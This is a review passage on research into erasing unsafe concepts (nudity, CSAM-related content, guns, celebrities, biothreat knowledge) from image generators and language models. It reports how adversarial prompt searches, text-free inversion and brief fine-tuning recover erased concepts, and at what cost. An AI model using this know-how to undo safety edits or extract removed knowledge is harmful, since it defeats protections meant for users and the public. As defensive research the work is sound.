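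Several methods from 2026 are reported to ease the trade-off between thorough removal and side effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that edits fail because developers erase a single word, while a concept such as nudity covers many words that the model represents differently. Their method searches for an embedding near the centre of that group and uses it to guide the edit. In tests that searched for altered wording to recover nudity, the method lowered the recovery rate from 76.1% to 26.1% for ESD and from 64.8% to 5.6% for AdvUnlearn. These tests used prompts, so they provide little evidence about what the model could do with visual context.

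*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes a method that changes only the first block of the text encoder. The paper reports a good balance between removing concepts and preserving image quality, and the edited encoder also works in Flux, a newer generator, without further training. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance by design, because the denoising network keeps everything it learned. As with AdvUnlearn, anyone with the model's weights can swap the original encoder back in.

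Lee and colleagues' early experiments also show that removing nudity more thoroughly can make a model's images match ordinary captions less well. An existing edit to the encoder reduced nudity on a set of test prompts from 24.8% to 7.1%. A stronger version reduced it to 0.8%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell to 0.187, compared with 0.310 for the unedited model and 0.273 for the milder edit.

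In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) mainly try to preserve concepts closely related to the erased one. Their edit pushes a concept away from its old representation but limits how far it can move from a general category, so that erasing Barack Obama does less harm to pictures of Will Smith. The table shows their results for nudity. The last column measures how much the edited model's pictures of ordinary scenes differ from the original model's, and lower is better.

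| Method | Recovered with a learned input | Recovered with altered wording | Change in ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 79% | 92% | 4.05 |
| STEREO | 4% | 8% | 139.47 |
| Push–pull | 20% | 83% | 1.43 |

The new method changes ordinary pictures very little and resists learned inputs fairly well, but a search for altered wording still recovered nudity in 83% of cases. The search took about 11 minutes on average and required access to the model's weights. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that their edit includes no training against such searches, and suggest combining it with STEREO's. Their results on FLUX are encouraging, but they tested only three concepts, too few to establish how well the method works there.

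VisualErase (Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) makes the strongest claim. It pairs each picture of a concept with a version that lacks it, such as the same scene with clothes added, and trains the model to turn the noisy original into the altered version, with the caption and with an empty one. Across seven recovery tests, the highest success rate was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift's face and 0.1% for nudity. FID rose slightly for the style and nudity edits, from 14.0 to between 14.7 and 15.5, and did not rise for the celebrity edit.

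Six of the seven tests look for prompts or embeddings. The seventh works backwards from pictures to noise that might reproduce them, without using text. STEREO did very well on the text-based tests, but the seventh test recovered Van Gogh's style in 46% of cases, Swift's face in 94% and nudity in 47.5%. By this measure STEREO had not reduced nudity at all, since the unedited model's rate was 42.4%.

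Testing parts of the method separately helps to explain the difference. Training only the model's response to captions still allowed the text-free test to recover Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases. Training only its response to an empty caption reduced this to 2%. Many earlier edits mainly change how the model responds to the concept's name, which would explain why they fail when the test contains no name.

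VisualErase may therefore come closer to destroying a concept than earlier methods, but the tests are too narrow to establish that. They cover only one style, one celebrity and nudity, all in a single model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some of the same researchers also developed the text-free test, so a different test by another group would be useful. For the style, a result of zero in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The 8% for Swift, however, may be too high, because the researchers found no recognisable likeness in the pictures that the face detector had flagged.

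Side effects also need broader tests. Xiang and colleagues measured quality on everyday captions, which would not show whether the model can still paint like Cézanne or draw people in swimwear. In some cases the nudity edit produced a blur instead of clothing. Like gradient ascent, the method also needs pictures of whatever it removes, so it can't be used on CSAM. None of the seven tests changes the edited weights, but anyone with an open-weight model can train it further.

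## Whether removed concepts return after further training

A concept removed from an image generator can return accidentally when someone fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated images. In deliberate relearning, someone trains the model on pictures of the concept to bring it back. An edit that withstands fine-tuning on unrelated images may still fail against deliberate relearning, so each needs its own test.

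Removed concepts can also return by accident in closed models. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many companies let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface without giving them the weights. A customer who fine-tunes on harmless images could unknowingly weaken the company's safety edit.

### The first systematic account

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named the accidental return of erased concepts "concept resurgence" and measured it for seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ESD, MACE, UCE and SalUn, as well as SDD and EraseDiff, which also fine-tune the model away from a concept, and SHS, which first looks for the weights most involved in the concept. The erased concepts were 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence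 and self-harm.

The researchers then fine-tuned each edited model on other images of the same general kind. For example, after erasing the 100 celebrities, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased concept appeared before and after this training.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
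| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

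For several methods, further training on harmless images reversed the edit almost completely. UCE looks far more durable, but its result for unsafe content is weak evidence of this, because 64.9% of pictures still contained that content after the edit, before any further training. The supposedly unrelated training images were also somewhat related to the removed concepts. Training on pictures of ten celebrities may restore a general ability to draw famous faces, and pictures of landscapes might not have the same effect.

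Very little further training was enough to bring back some erased concepts. In a version of the test with ten erased celebrities, MACE's rate reached 12% after only 20 weight updates, and 16% after a full run of 1,000 updates with only 50 images.

Erasing more concepts at once clearly worsened their return with ESD, for both celebrities and objects, but not with the other six methods. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the larger task as harder for ESD but do not isolate a cause, so the result warrants caution only about ESD.

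They also found that an erased concept could return when the prompt asked for something else. After they erased cars and fine-tuned the model, a prompt for an airplane sometimes produced a car. In tests on 2,000 prompts, this happened at most 0.8% of the time, with SDD, and never with three of the seven methods. Even a rare failure is a problem for a service with millions of users, because the people who see the removed content have not asked for it.

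UCE changes only the cross-attention layers, so the celebrities it erased might have stayed erased because later training missed those layers. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the layers directly, and the celebrities still appeared less than 1% of the time. They suspect that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps a name directly to a more general concept, though this would help less with content that has no single name.

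### Why a small edit can come undone

An edit usually changes how the model responds to a concept and leaves the rest unchanged. Most of what the model learned about faces, bodies or brushwork therefore remains, and later training can reconnect a prompt to it. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that no longer draws nudity but can still draw skin.

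Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, trace the return of removed concepts to how developers train the edit. One part of the training loss pushes the model away from the concept, while another keeps its weights near their old values to preserve its ability to make harmless pictures. The edit stops at a compromise between the two. Ordinary training on other images doesn't include the push away from the concept, so the weights can move back towards the original model.

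Replacing a concept with an anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, does not fully avoid this. When the training image contains little noise, it still plainly shows Grumpy Cat, so the prediction for "cat" is a poor target. DiMUM, a method by Yuan and colleagues, instead pairs the unwanted prompt with real replacement images and uses the ordinary training loss, so the model can settle into a new stable state. They report that its removals hold up better under later training on unrelated images than those of earlier methods.

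Suriyakumar and colleagues studied the same process in a much simpler, linear model. They call the directions in which the concept once affected the weights the erased directions, and derive a minimum for how far later training moves the weights along them:

change ≥ 2 · √((1 − a) · g) / (a · v + 1 − a)

Here a ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the training image contains less noise, g is the overlap between the erased directions and those in which training on the new images changes the weights, and v is how much the new images vary along the erased directions. With a = 0.9, g = 0.01 and v = 1, the minimum is about 0.06. If v is 0.1, it rises to about 0.33. A slight overlap can therefore have a large effect when the new images vary little along the erased directions.

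The researchers conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but their formula does not establish this. They define g as the smallest overlap, which is zero if even one direction in the new training is unrelated to the concept, and the minimum return is then also zero. The analysis usefully illustrates how unrelated training could restore a concept, but it does not prove that this must happen in a real generator.

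### Preparing an edit for later training

ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, rehearses later training while making the edit. It minimises

H(w) + α · D(w) + β · (H(w′) − H(w))

where w stands for the edited weights and w′ for the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. H measures how well the model can produce unsafe images, and D how far its harmless pictures have changed. The last term penalises any unsafe ability that the simulated training restores. Tracing every step of that training would take too much memory, so the method estimates the effect from its end point.

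The researchers edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove sexual content, then fine-tuned it on two collections of ordinary pictures, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that a nudity detector flagged, averaged over three runs. For the unedited model, the share was 36.0%.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
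|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

AdvUnlearn, which trains a model to resist adversarial prompts, lost most of its benefit after further training on DiffusionDB. A model that resists such prompts may therefore still regain removed concepts when trained further.

Much of ResAlign's success comes from varying the rehearsals. Without any rehearsal, the rate after training on DreamBench++ was 22.7%. Rehearsing with one fixed set of images and settings lowered it only to 18.3%, while varying the images lowered it to 3.2%, and varying both images and settings lowered it to 1.9%. An edit rehearsed on one kind of training can evidently fail to survive other kinds.

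Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that ordinary edits leave the model at a sharp minimum, where it is safe but small changes to the weights quickly make it unsafe. ResAlign should find a flatter region. Their argument treats the changes from fine-tuning as small and random, but real training moves the weights in a particular direction, so the argument explains the accidental return of removed concepts better than deliberate relearning.

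The edit takes about an hour on one chip and has little effect on ordinary image quality. However, it uses gradient ascent on unsafe images, which can make the model produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures for unsafe prompts. Using ESD's training target instead made the pictures more coherent but weakened the protection, with a rate of 11.8% after further training on DiffusionDB.

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) compares such methods using a single score that combines safety, prompt accuracy, image quality and resistance to harmless fine-tuning. The score is a harmonic mean, so a very poor result on one measure pulls it down. For the most resistant methods, fine-tuning with LoRA generally weakened safety less than fine-tuning all the weights. Three people checked 250 of the images, and the automatic classifiers missed about 11% of those the people considered unsafe.

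### Attention heads and SHACE

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers report "erasure persistence" alongside initial removal and image quality. They measure it by running the same recovery tests before and after fine-tuning and comparing the success rates. They also look for the parts of the network that make edits fragile.

An attention layer contains several parallel units called heads, each of which picks out different information. The researchers fine-tuned the unedited model on five subjects (a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower) and recorded how much each head's output changed. One of their measures is

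similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

where U₀ and U hold the r main directions of the head's output before and after training. A value of 1 means that the directions are the same, and 0 that they have nothing in common. They also compared the strength of the output, and ranked the heads by both.

After the researchers fine-tuned edited models, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads were closer to those of the original model than the outputs of other heads were. The researchers interpret this as later training restoring these heads to their old role, which undoes any part of the edit stored there. But they compared the distances only after fine-tuning, so some of these heads may have stayed close to the original throughout.

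The SHACE method freezes the 30 stable heads during the edit, so the change has to be made in other weights. The edit uses a target like ESD's, with example pictures and several descriptions of the concept.

The main experiment erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then used four photographs to teach the model to draw a particular dog. It tested three personalisation methods: LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. In each cell of the table, the first figure is how often ordinary prompts produced a gun, and the second is how often a search for altered prompts did.

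| Method | No fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% / 20% | 24% / 51% | 6% / 60% | 10% / 46% |
| UCE | 8% / 36% | 10% / 48% | 10% / 42% | 14% / 56% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% / 64% | 30% / 70% | 32% / 68% | 28% / 56% |
| SPM | 22% / 60% | 24% / 68% | 26% / 66% | 30% / 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% / 10% | 14% / 48% | 14% / 40% | 10% / 38% |
| ResAlign | 4% / 36% | 8% / 56% | 4% / 36% | 8% / 34% |
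| SHACE | 0% / 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 18% | 2% / 22% |

SPM adds small adapters to the model, and Co-Erasing guides the edit with images as well as text. Co-Erasing initially matched SHACE on these two tests but became much easier to bypass after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog. With ESD and LoRA, ordinary prompts produced few guns, but altered prompts produced them three times as often as before. A developer who repeated only the test with ordinary prompts after fine-tuning would have missed most of the damage.

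However, P4D, a different method of searching for prompts, recovered guns from the ESD model 47% of the time before DreamBooth training but only 24% afterwards. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 prompts per test, so the difference between 2% and 6% may be only two pictures.

SHACE's advantage held in several other conditions. With SHACE, ordinary prompts produced a gun 8% of the time after three times as much DreamBooth training, and 4% after training on a person or a vase instead of the dog. The rate was also 4% with each of two fine-tuning methods that had not been used to choose the heads, compared with 14% and 12% for ResAlign.

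The evidence that the choice of heads matters is weaker. Without frozen heads, DreamBooth raised the rate on ordinary prompts from 0% to 34%. Freezing the stable heads held it to 6%, but freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones held it to 4%. On altered prompts, freezing the stable heads did better, with a rate of 16% compared with 42% for the random heads and 38% for the least stable, though most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Limiting which parts of the model an edit can change seems to help, whichever heads the developer freezes.

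The results for nudity were less favourable. With SHACE, the success rate of altered prompts rose from 14% to between 26% and 32%, depending on the fine-tuning method. With ResAlign, it started at 38% and never exceeded 40%, a smaller change, but SHACE remained safer overall. With UCE, which had been durable for celebrities, the rate for ordinary prompts rose from 28% to more than 50% under all three methods. The detector counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so these rates overstate how much explicit content the models produced.

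### Deliberate relearning

All the training in the SHACE tests used unrelated images. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor other edits to a model's weights can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone trains the model on it.

Gao and colleagues compared accidental return with deliberate relearning. They removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each edited model for 300 updates on either harmless images or images of nudity. They repeated this with their own defence, meta-unlearning. The table shows the share of pictures generated from a set of test prompts that contained nudity. The unedited model's rate was 97.2%.

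| Method | Before | After harmless images | After nude images | Defended, after harmless images | Defended, after nude images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, weak | 6.3% | 14.8% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 26.1% |
| ESD-u, strong | 3.5% | 6.3% | 33.8% | 2.8% | 26.8% |
| ESD, all weights | 6.3% | 14.8% | 55.6% | 5.6% | 33.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 18.3% | 54.2% | 7.8% | 48.6% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 4.2% | 25.4% |
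| RECE | 4.9% | 7.8% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 13.4% |

Further training on harmless images raised the rate by 3 to 17 percentage points, and training on nude images raised it by 18 to 53. The result also depended on the specific images used, and UCE's rate reached 57.8% with a narrower set of nude images.

Meta-unlearning, like ResAlign, simulates later training, but it uses the erased content to do so. It is meant to slow relearning and, if relearning succeeds, to make the model lose related harmless skills, so someone who restored nudity would get a model that draws people badly. After one update on nude images, a defended model drew nothing human for the prompt "woman". Within 12 updates its pictures of women had improved, though they were still poor. The damage may therefore be only temporary if someone is willing to keep training.

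The defence reduced relearning in every row, but by less than 6 points for SDD. It also did worse than ResAlign in Li, Gu and colleagues' tests with harmless images, where its rate after further training on DiffusionDB was 15.2%. *GIFT* (2025) describes another defence against malicious fine-tuning that aims to preserve safe concepts.

ResAlign's developers also trained the models on a mix of harmless and sexual images. When sexual images made up at least 20% of the data, most of the other edited models came close to the unedited model's rate. ResAlign's rate also rose but stayed lower. The developers think perfect resistance may be impossible, because a user can teach the model the erased content as if it were a new subject.

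Many other tests of edited models leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot measure relearning. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CeFlune, which finds the parts of a network that respond most to a concept and trains them to respond as if the prompt were empty. CeFlune had the lowest average recovery rate across five attacks, but these also leave the weights unchanged, so the result does not show whether it would withstand deliberate relearning.

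### What would show lasting removal

A fair standard for removal is that an edited model should need as many images and as much training to relearn the concept as a similar model that was never trained on it. Requiring that the edited model be unable to relearn the concept at all is too strict, because even a model that was never trained on a concept may learn it easily. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, learned to draw the Pokémon character Sprigatito after a little fine-tuning, although the character was not in its original training data.

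Testing whether an edit fully removed a concept requires a comparison model trained from the beginning without it. Researchers would train both models on the same new images of the concept and record how quickly each learned to generate it. If the edited model learned faster, some of its old knowledge would have survived the edit. If both learned equally fast, the edit would have matched the effect of filtering the training data, although a determined user could still add the concept through further training.

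The training would also have to continue until the results stopped improving, because a low rate after 300 updates may only mean that the defence delays relearning. The tests should include fine-tuning of all the weights as well as LoRA, different sets of images, and a user who knows how the defence works. Testers should search for altered prompts after each round of training, since the ESD results for guns show that tests with ordinary prompts can miss a large loss of protection.

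None of the tests above involved someone with a large collection of the erased content and ample computing power. Gao and colleagues stopped after 300 updates, and ResAlign's longest published comparison ran for 500 updates on harmless images. SHACE was tested for up to 600 updates on a few pictures of a dog. A small company or a committed individual could train for much longer, since the fine-tuning that weakened Friedrich and colleagues' filtered models needed only one chip.

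## Evidence from models that write text

The strongest evidence that filtering can withstand deliberate attempts to teach a model the removed material comes from text-only language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without material about biological threats. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards.

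### Filtering text about biological threats

The filter had up to two stages. The researchers built a blocklist by using a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, which cleared more than 90% of the collection. The researchers then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

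The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training run and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more academic text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, because the classifier only had to check documents that a simple word search had flagged.

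The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to such threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that scored each possible answer without showing the model the others. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests. The last column of the table shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

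| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, with classifier in final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing, and they lost little or no general ability. But the unfiltered model did not know much about the subject either. The researchers had stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original questions, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model.

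### How much fine-tuning the filtered models resisted

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains small add-ons to scramble a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The two methods worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on specialist papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Filtering also held up when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered image generator, by contrast, lost most of its advantage after fine-tuning on safe pictures.

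The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a very large number. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think good training data would be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000.

The researchers also added documents full of deliberate errors to the final training stage, to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and on some tests it raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

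### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtering can remove facts from a model without removing its ability to read and apply them when they are in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions that included the abstract.

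This weakness matters most when a model can search the web, because the user then does not have to find the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The developer of a closed model could even make use of the weakness by filtering the training data and then giving only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

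### Follow-up studies and criticism

Later experiments have found both larger and smaller effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for unwanted content. Token filtering can remove one unwanted sentence from an otherwise harmless document and keep the rest.

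Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The model trained with document filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, a method that edits a finished language model, while document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

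Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found much weaker resistance. Their document filter removed 20% of the training text, but further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text undid the filter's effect on a model with 1 billion weights. That is roughly five tokens for every million in the model's original training. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed only to 150,000.

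The results differ partly because the studies measured success differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. A model might quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles but few of the facts, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The increase was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may work even better at larger sizes, but 2 million tokens is still very little text.

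Results from biology also suggest that undoing a filter can be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

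Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They say this run is enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted it. Either way, the cost of computing would stop hardly anyone, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to get the fine-tuning data and use it well.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the models' apparent resistance to tampering may come from how the weights happen to express the models' behavior, rather than from the removal of information through filtering.

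A developer may also want to keep a capability for some users and remove it for others. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, train a model to store sensitive knowledge in separate modules. Removing a module gives roughly the same result as training on filtered data. Offering five versions this way took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models.

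### Facts and behaviour

Filtering seems less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at keeping models from learning specific facts. Li, Chen and colleagues found that language models trained partly on 4chan posts were easier to steer away from toxic language than models trained on clean text. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another group, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, but it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of compliance.

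Evidence from text models suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. A model can learn the words and habits behind a toxic reply from almost anywhere in its training data.

Rathi and Radford's results fit this distinction. They taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more harmless requests. They think this model only had to tell familiar from unfamiliar material. Toxic language is harder to recognise this way because the same words appear in harmless text.

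### Editing models that read images

A model that answers questions about pictures can reach the same fact in more than one way. Given a photo of Taylor Swift, it might recognise her and link her face to a stored birthplace. An edit could remove its ability to recognise her, the stored birthplace, or the link between them. If the edit removes only the link, the model can still give the birthplace when someone types her name.

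*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), introduced one of the main tests of such edits. The researchers created 500 fictional people, each with a computer-generated face and personal details, and fine-tuned two models on this data. They tried to remove what the models had learned about 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. To check whether the edits worked beyond the exact training examples, they reworded the questions and showed the faces from new angles.

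Editing with text alone worked better when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, while editing with pictures and text worked better on multiple-choice questions about a picture. The most effective methods, including gradient ascent, also tended to do more damage to the model's other abilities. Instructing the model not to reveal private information did less damage but was generally less effective.

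The models had learned about these fictional people only shortly before the edit, so the results may not apply to facts learned during the original training. CLEAR, a similar test with 200 fictional authors, has the same limitation. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small changes to the training settings often made models collapse on CLEAR, and treats its CLEAR results only as supplementary evidence.

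#### Removing harmful answers

Privacy edits usually target a named person, but harmful advice may span a whole passage. In *SafeEraser*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a test for removing such advice, with 3,000 images and 28,800 question-answer pairs. They edited two versions of LLaVA, the image-reading model whose training data Kanjula and colleagues had audited.

The table shows their results for the smaller version. Harmless look-alikes pair a question from the harmful set with a harmless picture. The two right-hand columns show how often the model failed to answer these questions, and its average score on standard tests.

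| Method | Harmful answers to new questions | Failures on harmless look-alikes | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.5% | 0% | 64.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 100% | 15.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on harmless answers | 1.6% | 100% | 26.1 |
| Training to refuse | 0.1% | 100% | 63.7 |
| Training to refuse, plus look-alikes | 0.2% | 30.3% | 64.4 |

Gradient ascent removed harmful answers by making the model almost useless. Training the model to refuse preserved its general ability, but it refused every harmless query that resembled a harmful one because it had learned to react to the wording of the question and ignore the picture. Adding such harmless queries to the training data reduced the refusal rate on them to 30.3%, which would still frustrate many users. A refusal does not show that training removed the harmful knowledge, and none of these scores measures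 whether further training would restore the harmful answers.

#### Whether removal carries over between text and images

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested facts that models had learned in their original training. Their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise from either a name or a picture. They edited each model using text alone or text with pictures, then asked the same questions in both forms. They used different pictures for editing and testing.

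The next table shows the share of questions that Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion weights, answered correctly. Negative preference optimisation makes the correct text less likely without specifying a replacement. Refusal training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know. In both cases the researchers adjusted all the model's weights.

| Edited with | Tested with | Before | Negative preference optimisation | Refusal training |
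|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Text | Picture and text | 82.6% | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| Picture and text | Picture and text | 82.6% | 45.2% | 48.8% |
| Picture and text | Text | 85.1% | 62.9% | 64.3% |

To compare tests with different starting scores, the researchers used the relative reduction:

reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

With negative preference optimisation, editing with text cut correct answers by 41% when the question named the subject, but by only 14% when a picture replaced the name. Editing with pictures carried over better to the other type of question, cutting correct answers by 45% on picture questions and 26% on text questions. The same pattern appeared with all four editing methods and in a model with 32 billion weights.

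One possible explanation is that an edit made with text mainly changes how the model responds to a name, as some concept-erasure methods do in image generators. The model may then still reach the same fact when given a picture instead of the name. A developer who tests such an edit only with text could greatly overestimate how much it removed.

Even after the most effective edit, the model could still answer almost half the questions. Questions that linked two facts were harder to suppress, with accuracy falling from 66.9% to 50.7% at best. The same edit also reduced accuracy on related facts the model should have kept, from 80.8% to 66.1%.

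Deliberate attempts to extract removed information also work better when they use pictures as well as text. *MemLeak* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, in which attacks using both succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 39% for text alone. *MemLeak* also describes POPS, a method that recovered supposedly erased knowledge through altered prompts and fine-tuning.

These studies all edit trained models. O'Brien and colleagues list filtered multimodal models as future work, so it is uncertain whether filtering would make an image-reading model as resistant as their text models.

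### Why filtering looks more durable for text

*Deep Ignorance* reports that text models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while in the image-generator study that filtered out images of children, less than an hour of fine-tuning undid most of the effect. There are at least four plausible hypotheses for this large difference.

One possible explanation is that a model can work out how something looks from related examples more easily than it can work out a fact. It can't infer one person's birthplace from thousands of other people's, but a model that can draw adults has already learned much of what it needs to draw children. The protein results count against a simple version of this idea. Those models could not make up for the missing viral proteins by learning from other proteins, yet fine-tuning restored the lost performance with little compute.

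Researchers could test this by removing two kinds of invented creature from an image generator's training data. Some would combine familiar parts, such as a cat's body and a bird's wings, and others would have arbitrary markings. If composition explains the difference, the generator should need many more examples to relearn the creatures with arbitrary markings.

The filters may also have differed in how much they missed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, whereas the child filter missed many images of children. But incomplete filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 quickly learned to draw a Pokémon character that did not exist when it was trained. Researchers could measure the effect of incomplete filtering by putting known amounts of the removed material back into a text collection and an image collection, then comparing how much fine-tuning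 each model needs.

Differences in how researchers define success could matter even more. The child-image study counted how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. By that standard, a language model that only guesses on four-option questions would also fail, because

1 − (1 − 0.25)¹¹ ≈ 0.96

so 11 attempts would be enough. The filtered image generators needed 9 to 12 with ordinary prompts. In practice, though, a user can see which picture succeeded but may not be able to tell which of 11 answers is correct. The same low success rate can therefore offer real protection for facts and almost none for pictures.

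Researchers could check this explanation by fine-tuning the existing *Deep Ignorance* models again and measuring both how well they predict specialist text and how many questions they answer correctly. If prediction recovered within a few hundred thousand tokens while the answers stayed poor, the choice of test would explain much of the gap between the *Deep Ignorance* results and those of Glarou and Jaggi.

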